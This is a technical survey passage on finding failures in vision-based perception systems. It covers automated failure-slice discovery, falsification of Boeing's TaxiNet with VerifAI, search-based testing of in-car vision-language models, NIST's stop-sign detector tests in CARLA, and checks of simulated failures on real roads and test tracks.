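Photographs come without a list of scene features, so the method of Kim and colleagues can't use them directly, but models that describe images can supply the list. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes such as visibility, background clutter and sharpness, and to tag every image. It then checks combinations of three tags that at least ten images share, and reports those where the detector's average IoU is more than 0.2 below its overall average.

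On cars and pedestrians in KITTI photographs, this gave between 2,014 and 4,808 failure groups for each of four detectors. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, which suggests that some images are hard for all four. Chen and colleagues used the groups to select 500 extra training images for one detector. These raised its mean average precision from 65.1% to 68.3%, while 500 images picked at random raised it to 65.5%.

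Automatic tags are sometimes wrong, which can hide a weakness. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, correct for this by checking 60 tags of each kind by hand. In an invented example, 70% of pedestrians tagged "child" are children, and 95% of those tagged "adult" are adults. The detector misses 30% of the first group and 12% of the second. If c and a are the true miss rates for children and adults, then

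0.70c + 0.30a = 0.30
0.05c + 0.95a = 0.12

which gives c = 38% and a = 11%. The detector is therefore worse at finding children than the tags suggest. The calculation assumes that wrongly tagged children are no harder to detect than other children, which may not hold if both models struggle with the same blurred images. With this correction, the researchers found a group of pedestrians in real driving images that a Faster R-CNN detector missed 22% of the time, compared with about 6% overall. Hidden pedestrians, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of its weak groups.

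Several thousand tag combinations are too many to read, and they express relations poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify what hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses whole sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes the sentences from general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model, which can process images, then rates how well each sentence fits each object on a scale from 0 to 1. The method keeps a sentence only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the rating rises. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

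Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs in which experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Of the ten objects that their method matched best to each kind, 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. Their method described failures in 102 sentences, and HiBug2 described them in 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged 74% of the sentences relevant to a known kind of failure, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

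Two features of the test make these results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers replaced all detector errors outside the 21 kinds with correct answers, so the test included no stray errors. The language model that proposed the sentences also served as the judge, and it may favour its own phrasing.

The descriptions did help with retraining. When Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to training images that matched the sentence about hidden bicycles, a detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on all bicycle images. They did not try the same weighting with a randomly chosen group of bicycle images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the sentence rather than the training method.

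## Searching for failures: an aircraft taxiing camera and an in-car camera

Kim and colleagues could learn rules from random scenes because their detector failed on 10 to 38% of them. Random sampling is slow when failures are rarer. If one scene in 10,000 causes a failure and each scene takes half a minute to simulate, finding the first failure takes 83 hours on average. Falsification is an automatic search for scenes in which a system violates a stated requirement. It usually chooses the next scene based on the results of earlier ones.

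The VerifAI toolkit runs this search as a loop:

1. A sampler picks a value for each scene feature.
2. The simulator builds the scene and runs the system in it.
3. A monitor compares what happened with the requirement and computes a score.
4. VerifAI stores the values and the score in a table and passes the score back to the sampler, which picks the next scene.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) extended Scenic so that a program can leave some values for VerifAI to choose. A tester can, for example, draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution but let a search algorithm choose the distance between them. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway.

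### Scoring a near miss

Boeing requires TaxiNet to keep the plane within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests the plane started up to 8 metres away, so Fremont and colleagues gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. VerifAI turns this requirement into a number called the robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Here it works out as

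robustness = 1.5 m − (largest distance from the centreline between seconds 10 and 30)

Four invented runs show how it behaves:

| Run | Largest distance after 10 seconds | Robustness | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 m | +1.1 | met |
| B | 1.4 m | +0.1 | barely met |
| C | 2.0 m | −0.5 | violated |
| D | 31.5 m | −30 | violated, plane off the runway |

A pass-or-fail result would be the same for A and B. The robustness score shows that B came close to failing, so scenes similar to B are a good place to look next. The score only helps if it changes gradually as the scene changes. If a failure occurs in one narrow range and every scene outside it scores about the same, the score can't guide the search.

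### Choosing the next scene

Two of VerifAI's simplest samplers, random sampling and the Halton sequence, do not use the score. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes how to generate a Halton sequence by writing each sample's number in a prime base, reversing its digits and putting them after the point. In base 2, samples 1 to 5 are 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, which become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8. For a time of day between 6:00 and 18:00, this gives 12:00, 9:00, 15:00, 7:30 and 13:30. Each new value falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. A second feature uses base 3, a third uses base 5, and so on, so that the features' values do not rise and fall together.

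The other two samplers use the score. Cross-entropy sampling divides the range of each feature into intervals and gives each interval a probability. It then shifts probability towards the intervals that produced the worst scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenes not yet simulated and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates a scene whose predicted score is bad or very uncertain. Fitting the model takes computation, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

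*VERIFAI* includes an example in which a simulated car must change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car. A network based on SqueezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes at 15 metres. The search could vary the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. It found a scene in which the network missed the orange cones because the car behind them was also orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and the two cars collided.

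### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

TaxiNet consists mainly of a neural network and a hand-written controller. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. The controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The flight simulator X-Plane renders the images and computes the plane's motion, so each steering command affects the next image.

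The Boeing team did not tell the Berkeley team which images had been used for training, so the testers did not know where to expect gaps. Their program varied six features: the plane's sideways position (up to 8 metres from the centreline), its position along 2,000 metres of runway, its heading (up to 30 degrees off), cloud type, amount of rain, and time of day (6:00 to 18:00).

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet violated the requirement 44.8% of the time, and in 9.1% of all runs the plane left the runway. Plotting the robustness against each feature revealed three main problems:

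- In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, the plane veered off completely. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings.
- On clear afternoons, performance went up and down from one hour to the next.

The third problem took more work to explain. TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8:00, but much worse under a clear sky at 14:00. Brightness could not be the cause, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make it much fainter. They fixed the plane's position, varied only the time, and ran the tests with and without shadows in X-Plane. Without shadows, the fluctuations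 disappeared. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the comparisons in the previous two sections, because only the suspected feature changed.

The result may not hold for every version of the system. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the evening shadow did not significantly affect a TaxiNet controller, possibly because the network or the success criterion differed.

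Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network three times, each time with as many images as in the original training set.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes at the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

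If each figure comes from about 4,000 runs, the 95% margin on a difference between two of the retrained networks is under 2 percentage points in the middle column. Chance could explain the gap between random and Halton scenes there, but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6%. The networks may also differ because of chance in training, which these margins leave out. Most of the improvement came just from training on varied scenes. The retrained networks performed consistently throughout the day, but the first two still failed at the crossing. The last one did better there but worse on most of the rest of the runway. Even at the crossing, the plane typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Fremont and colleagues note that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet is only a prototype.

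They used cross-entropy sampling to locate the weak spots of the network retrained with random scenes, without relying on a plot. At the start, every 200-metre stretch of runway had a 10% probability of being sampled. After about 1,200 runs, the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres had 79%, the one before it 16%, and the first 200 metres 5%.

However, training on those failures did not help. The researchers continued training the same network with 20% more images from one of three sources. Extra images from the general program raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Images from the distribution that the search found left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues had improved SqueezeDet by adding counterexamples, so the benefit evidently depends on the case. The images of the crossing may have lowered the rate because they were too uniform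 and hardly showed the markings that the network needs elsewhere.

### Harmless and harmful errors

When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the plane met the requirement every time. All the failures therefore came from the network, though many of its errors cause no failure.

Suppose the network always places the plane 1 metre too far to the left but gets the heading right. The controller steers until the estimated distance is zero, so the plane settles 1 metre to the right of the centreline. The plane still meets the requirement, although every distance estimate is wrong. A constant error of 2 metres would make it violate the requirement. A much larger error in a single image might do no harm, because a taxiing plane moves little before the next image gives a better estimate. The average error over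 a set of test images does not distinguish these cases.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, separated harmful errors from harmless ones on a TaxiNet system. They calculated all the starting positions and headings from which the plane would eventually leave the runway, once with the real network and once with perfect estimates. A plane that starts near the edge and pointing outwards, for example, may leave the runway even with perfect estimates, so they attributed to the network only the additional failures that occurred with its estimates.

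Many of the failures were near the runway's edges, where the camera shows little of the runway if the plane points away from the centreline. Others happened in the morning, when the network mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline. The plane taxied correctly when the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the strip was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness caused failures by hiding the real centreline.

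The painted strip also shows how easily random tests miss a failure. Random search needed 145 simulations on average to find it once, so a test of 200 random runs would miss it about a quarter of the time. Chakraborty and Bansal queried the network once for each of about a million combinations of position and heading, then worked backwards from the edge of the runway to find which combinations lead there. This took 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from each combination would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The method suits a system with three changing quantities, but each further quantity multiplies the number of combinations.

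Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia narrowed the search in another way, by simulating a car first with a perfect image classifier and then with one that is always wrong. The car has a radar that covers 30 metres and a camera for obstacles farther away. If both versions crash or both avoid a crash at a given speed and distance, the classifier makes no difference there, so only the remaining combinations of speed and distance need testing with real classifiers.

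Even there, some errors were harmless. At 25 miles per hour, a misread image led to a crash when the obstacle was 40 metres ahead, but when it was 45 metres ahead, the car stayed at least 7.67 metres away from it despite the error. Another classifier failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, which had no effect because the radar takes over at that range.

### Searching rendered car interiors

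A camera inside a car can check whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or a baby is on the front seat. Some manufacturers are considering doing this with vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Sorokin and Friedl, who work at BMW, tested such models with a search method called ISU-Test in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026).

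A renderer produces an image of the car interior from a list of features, including the driver's build, expression, shirt and seat belt, the position of a phone, a child seat and its direction, luggage, drinks and the light. Each model answers 12 questions about the image, and its score is the weighted share of correct answers. Eight questions, such as those about the seat belt and the baby, count 0.10 each. The other four, about gender, expression and two drinks, count 0.05 each. The test has no vehicle in the loop to show which errors do harm, so it relies instead on these weights, which the researchers set with BMW experts.

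The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a group of random scenes and favours those with low scores. It then swaps features between pairs of scenes, changes single features at random (for example, by dimming the light), and renders and scores the results. It also favours scenes that differ from earlier ones and replaces exact duplicates with random scenes. The best candidates form the next group.

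The table shows the percentage of tested scenes that failed under a strict rule and a lenient one. Under the strict rule, a scene fails if any answer is wrong. The lenient rule has a threshold of 0.8, and one wrong answer is not enough for a scene to fail. ISU and ISU-Flash are BMW prototypes, and the other models date from 2025.

| Model | Any error, search | Any error, random | Threshold 0.8, search | Threshold 0.8, random |
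|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| ISU | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| ISU-Flash | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| MoonDream2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For ISU-Flash under the strict rule, a search found about 374 failures in 607 scenes, compared with 171 in 570 random scenes. Searching at most doubled the failure rate under the strict rule, because random scenes already produced many failures. Its advantage was larger for serious failures, which are rarer. On Gemini, a search found about 86 serious failures, compared with 8 in random scenes. MoonDream2, a small model, failed on every scene, so searching could not raise its failure rate.

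To measure diversity, Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing scenes into clusters of similar images and counted how many clusters each method reached. When the models answered questions, the search and random scenes both reached 95 to 100% of the clusters, so the search found more failures but hardly any new kinds. When the models described scenes freely, the search reached 79 to 86% of the clusters, compared with 24 to 74% for random scenes. Part of this gain is probably because the search found more failures, and more failures fall into more clusters.

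The free descriptions are also harder to judge, because a description fails if its wording differs too much from a reference text. In one published example, the researchers list the seat belt as missing from the description, although it describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat".

They then rebuilt 53 of the rendered scenes in a real car, with three people, real objects and a doll for the baby. Three independent judges confirmed that every photograph showed the same scene as its rendered counterpart. ISU-Flash was either right on both images or wrong on both for 89% of the answers.

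The 89% agreement covers all of ISU-Flash's answers, so it is not the share of failures that also occurred in the real car. The 53 scenes included ones that ISU-Flash had handled correctly, and most of its individual answers are right on any image. With 12 answers per scene, there are 636 comparisons, of which about 70 (11%) disagreed. If ISU-Flash had given 35 wrong answers on the rendered images only and 35 others on the photographs only, agreement would still be 89%, although no error had carried over. Some errors probably did carry over, but the published figure is not enough to show this. The useful number would be the share of wrong answers on rendered images that were also wrong on the photographs.

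### Rates, repeats and simulator flaws

A system's failure rate on scenes from a program can be estimated from random scenes, but not from the scenes in a search. ISU-Flash failed on 62% of the scenes in the search, but its estimated failure rate is 30%, the share of random scenes on which it failed. For this reason, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, calculated confidence intervals for Halton sampling, which approximates random sampling, but not for samplers that use the score. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that there are none.

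A search can also return the same failure many times. Cross-entropy sampling is especially prone to this, as when it concentrated on one stretch of runway. Reading 500 such counterexamples may teach no more than reading five. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that a test should find failures throughout the region where they occur, and question whether Pareto-based search, a common family of methods, does so.

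Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler to VerifAI that makes repeats less likely. It divides each feature's range into intervals and picks the interval with the highest value of

(share of failures so far) + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of runs so far and T is the number of runs in that interval. Suppose that after 100 runs, one interval has 20 failures in 50 runs and another has 1 in 5. The first gets 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries the second next, although it has failed less often. In seven driving scenarios, this method found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy sampling but spread them more widely.

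The third problem is that flaws in the simulator can cause failures. A search favors scenes with bad scores whatever the cause, so an unrealistic shadow that confuses the network can influence the search as strongly as a real weakness. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems leave their lane, and counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in other simulators. Searches in a single simulator found failures of which 47% were valid. Running every road in two simulators during the search raised the share to 70%.

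Two simulators can give the same result on most scenes and still produce different failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 62 to 79% of cases, depending on the driving system, but nearly all of these matches were passes. Fewer than one in ten failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one. This is an extreme comparison because the simple simulation replaces sensor data with the true positions of objects. Results may match more often between two simulators that both render images.

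Detailed simulation is slow, though. One of the driving systems needed 320 seconds per test in the detailed simulator and 80 in the simple one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict in which scenarios the two simulators would agree, and ran the detailed one only on the rest. Counting only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator, this method found about twice as many as using that simulator alone for the same amount of time. But it can miss failures. When they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 16 to 20% failed in the detailed one.

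## Stop signs in fog and behind obstacles: five detectors tested by NIST

A search is useful when there are too many possible scenes to simulate, but a tester who varies only a few features, with a few values each, can run every combination. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the CARLA simulator, a car drives straight towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, and each of five detectors has to recognise the sign early enough for the car to stop.

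Two of the detectors are YOLO models (YOLOv8 and YOLOv9). The other three are detection transformers: two versions of DETR, one built on a deeper network, and the faster RT-DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, not on CARLA images.

### A full grid of conditions

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Cloud | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Rain | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Fog density | 0%, 33%, 67% |
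| Sun's compass direction | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Sun's height | −10° (below the horizon), 23°, 57° |
| Obstacle | none; an ambulance hiding a little of the sign; an ambulance hiding more of it; a fire engine behind the sign, which camouflages it |

The test combines five settings, each with three values, and four obstacle conditions, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Each fog density occurs in 324 of them and is paired equally often with each value of the other settings, so comparing two densities isolates the effect of fog. The earlier weather test on SqueezeDet could not separate the effects of rain and darkness because it changed both together. A grid also includes every combination of its values, whereas random draws can miss some.

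However, a grid can miss failures that occur only between its values. This one would never reveal a failure limited to fog densities between 40% and 60%, although about 30% of random draws from the grid's full fog range would fall in that gap. Using finer steps quickly increases the number of scenarios, and ten values per setting would require 10⁵ × 4 = 400,000. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a fundamental limitation of their design and suggest random sampling or a guided search for future work.

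Some of the 972 scenarios are also redundant or odd. The sun's compass direction should matter little when the sun is below the horizon, and the grid includes heavy rain from a cloudless sky. A third of the scenarios take place in the dark and three quarters contain an obstacle, so the share that fail would not estimate how often a car fails on the road.

A second set of 1,056 scenarios is harsher. Rain, cloud and fog go up to 100%, and the obstacles include trees, bushes, a pole and a pedestrian. Some scenarios alter the sign itself with graffiti, an adversarial patch (a printed pattern designed to mislead detectors) or a low-resolution texture.

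### The distance a car needs to stop

Vassilev and colleagues judge the detectors by the car's stopping distance, which has two parts:

reaction distance = s × r / 3.6
braking distance = s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. Both distances are in metres. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h) and with a reaction time of 1 second, this gives:

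| Road | Friction | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.7 m |

The simulated tests use a limit of 25.55 m even in heavy rain, which makes them too lenient on wet roads. A friction coefficient of 0.25 is low for a wet road, but even 0.5 gives a stopping distance of 32 m. At 51 m, the sign also covers only a quarter as many pixels as at 25.5 m.

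The limit is lenient on dry roads too, because the formula assumes that the tyres use all the available friction. On dry asphalt, this means slowing by 7.2 metres per second every second, which is emergency braking, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 metres per second every second, the car would need about 43 m to stop.

### The pass criterion

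At each distance, every detector gives a confidence score for the stop sign, and any score below 0.20 counts as zero. The scenario passes if the mean of the five scores reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and stays at or above 0.75 afterward. The mean has to stay that high because a car that starts to brake and then no longer detects the sign might stop braking.

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose another distance-based measure, which accounts for variation in a detector's outputs. Both approaches address a weakness of precision and recall, which count a sign found at 10 m the same as one found at 40 m.

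The 0.75 threshold is strict. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average at least 0.94 for the scenario to pass. A failed scenario therefore doesn't mean that all five detectors failed. A car using only the best detector might have stopped in time, but the published case studies give only the combined scores.

Averaging also assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same for every detector, which is doubtful. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores with the share of boxes that were correct. In clear weather, the average gap was about 2 percentage points for three YOLO models and 44 points for DETR. They trained these detectors on driving photographs, so the figures may differ for the versions NIST tested.

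### What disagreement measures

Vassilev and colleagues also calculate the standard deviation of the five scores and use it as a rough indicator of uncertainty. Four invented cases show how it relates to the mean:

| Scores of the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | no |
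| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

A large standard deviation shows that at least one detector is wrong or unsure, but a small one shows only that the detectors agree. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, they can all be wrong together, and in the last row all five miss the sign. In a simulation, the tester can see this failure because they know the sign is there. On the road, the detectors would also give five zeros if there were no stop sign, so a car that relies on disagreement between them would get no warning.

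*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures such shared errors as the fraction of model pairs that give the same wrong answer. Five detectors form ten pairs, so the score is 3/10 if three detectors miss a sign and 1 if all five do. Shared misses are quite likely in the NIST test because all five detectors were trained on the same photographs and three of them have related designs.

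Studies of other image tasks also suggest that disagreement is a useful but limited warning. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used five networks to detect features of birds, such as leg colour, and found a moderate correlation of about −0.47 between disagreement and correct identification of the species. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), eight models agreed on 83.5% of images, including some on which people disagreed strongly.

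### Eight failures

With a clear sky and no obstacle, the mean confidence passes 0.75 well before the stopping distance and keeps rising. Vassilev and colleagues report that many other scenarios went equally well, but they don't say how many of the 2,028 passed. They describe eight failures in detail, four from each set. The distances in the last column are approximate.

| Obstacle or change to the sign | Weather and light | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Stays above 0.75 from |
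|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | clear, day | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance | 67% rain, night | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Ambulance | 67% rain, 33% cloud, day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance | 33% rain, 33% fog, 67% cloud, night | near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree | 100% rain and cloud, 57% fog, sun at 10° | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign | clear, sun at 75° | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign | clear, sun at −10° | 0.40 | 8 m |
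| Altered sign | 71% fog, sun at 10° | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

These delays are serious because a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13.4 m during a reaction time of 1 second. If it recognises the sign from 12 m away, it passes the sign before it starts to brake.

In the four ambulance scenarios, the obstacle causes most of the delay. The detectors recognise the sign only from 13.5 m in clear daylight, and in bad weather the car has to get another metre or two closer. It would help to know how much of the sign is visible at each distance, because if the ambulance hides nearly all of it until the car is 14 m away, a better detector could not do much, and the car would have to slow down because its view is blocked.

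Confidence also follows a very similar pattern in the first two altered-sign scenarios. It drops to 0.2 or less at around 30 m, recovers, and drops again to about 0.4 at 16.55 m. The altered sign is a more likely cause than sun glare, because the same drops occur with the sun high in the sky. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the result at −10° partly to severe sun glare, but a real sun 10 degrees below the horizon couldn't shine into the camera. Fog combined with a low sun seems to matter, since it lowers the mean confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02.

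The main evidence on weather comes from averages over the first set, where YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog density rose from 0 to 67%, whatever the obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues also compared the weather settings two at a time and found that fog and the sun's height had the largest effects. The scores varied most when the fog was thickest and the sun lowest. They show this for YOLOv8 and report similar trends for the other detectors. At its lowest setting the sun is below the horizon, so a low sun here largely means darkness.

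### Two drives with a real car

Vassilev and colleagues also used a camera on a human-driven test vehicle to record two approaches to a real stop sign. A person stood in front of the sign and hid part of it.

On the first drive, at 10 miles per hour, the detectors' mean confidence passed 0.75 at 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then rose above 0.75 again at 7 m. The drop violates the rule that confidence must stay high, but confidence had recovered before the car came within its stopping distance of about 6 m.

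The drop lasted roughly half a second to a second, so a car that tracks objects from one image to the next might not have reacted to it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five ways of altering stop signs, which fooled detectors about 45% of the time on average. None of the alterations made a car run the sign at normal speeds, because the tracking software had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

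The second drive, at 25 miles per hour, was a clear failure. The mean confidence and the standard deviation were both near zero from 39 m down to the stopping distance of about 19 m, so all five detectors missed the sign over that range. The mean passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. By the study's formula, a car relying on these detectors would have stopped nearly 7 m too late.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the drives confirm the simulation. The drives show that late detection, sudden drops in confidence and misses shared across detectors also occur with real images, so CARLA's graphics are not their only cause. But neither drive reproduced conditions from the simulation, passed an unobstructed sign, or tested the effect of fog or darkness. A stricter check would compare matched real and rendered images of the same scene.

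The two drives also differ greatly from each other, as the detectors recognised the sign at 28 m on one and at 13 m on the other. The person may have stood in a different place, or motion blur may have made the sign harder to recognise at the higher speed. One drive at each speed is not enough to tell why. NIST plans to connect its research vehicle to CARLA in a single test system, which could make closer comparisons easier.

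### Fog and darkness in photographs

Because the detectors learned from photographs, part of any drop in performance in CARLA may come from the rendering. The detectors did well in clear weather, so the graphics alone don't prevent them from recognising the sign. But Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies weather effects in particular, so its fog may be harder or easier for a detector than real fog.

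Mahin and colleagues used real photographs to test how weather and darkness affect detectors. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on another collection with fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with clear weather, average precision was 50 to 63% lower at night, 19 to 35% lower in rain and 16 to 24% lower in snow, but only 0 to 3% lower in fog.

The figure for fog is probably too low. It averages four types of object, including buses, but the foggy photographs contain only 23 buses, and the detectors did better on them than on buses in clear weather. Without buses, the smallest YOLO model's loss in fog rises from 0 to 5%. For pedestrians, the loss was 9 to 13% across all five detectors. Stop signs were not among the objects tested, but like pedestrians, they are small, so fog may affect them more than it affects cars.

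Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested three models trained on general image collections, using 750 hand-labelled images from real drives. Their eight types of object include stop signs. The table shows mean average precision, averaged here over four kinds of route (campus, highway, residential and rural):

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
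|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

Darkness was the worst condition for all three models, as in the simulation. Fog was not unusually hard on average, but its effect varied widely. YOLOv8 scored 16.8% in fog on the highway and 53.1% in fog on rural roads, its highest score for any route and condition. Each combination of route and condition has only 30 images, so some of this variation is due to chance, and the fog may also have been thicker on some drives. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial drops in fog for detectors trained in clear weather, and proposes a method that adapts the newer RF-DETR to fog while it is in use.

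Poor visibility has also played a part in crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver in time (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

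## Finding the simulated failure on real roads

The two drives by Vassilev and colleagues showed that detectors can miss a real stop sign, but neither drive repeated a scene that had failed in CARLA. A tester can check whether a particular simulated failure also occurs in the real world by rebuilding the scene physically or searching recorded driving data for similar scenes. A scenario program helps with both because it specifies which features define the scene and what values they may take.

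### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues rebuilt simulated scenes for a complete self-driving car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They made a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and loaded it into LG's driving simulator, LGSVL.

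In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The program draws three values: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres. Because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, a pedestrian straight ahead has to be almost touching the car to make a run unsafe. A pedestrian beside the car can make it unsafe without a near-collision, since the sides are only 0.95 metres from the centre.

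In simulation, 2% of 1,294 random cases were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases for the track: two that failed (F1 and F2), three that passed but had values similar to those of failing cases (M1 to M3), and two that passed and had only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). They left out another group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

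| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

On the track, 5 of the 8 runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that had passed were safe (93.3%). *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes the 62.5% as the share of unsafe scenarios that led to real collisions, but only one of the 23 runs ended in a collision.

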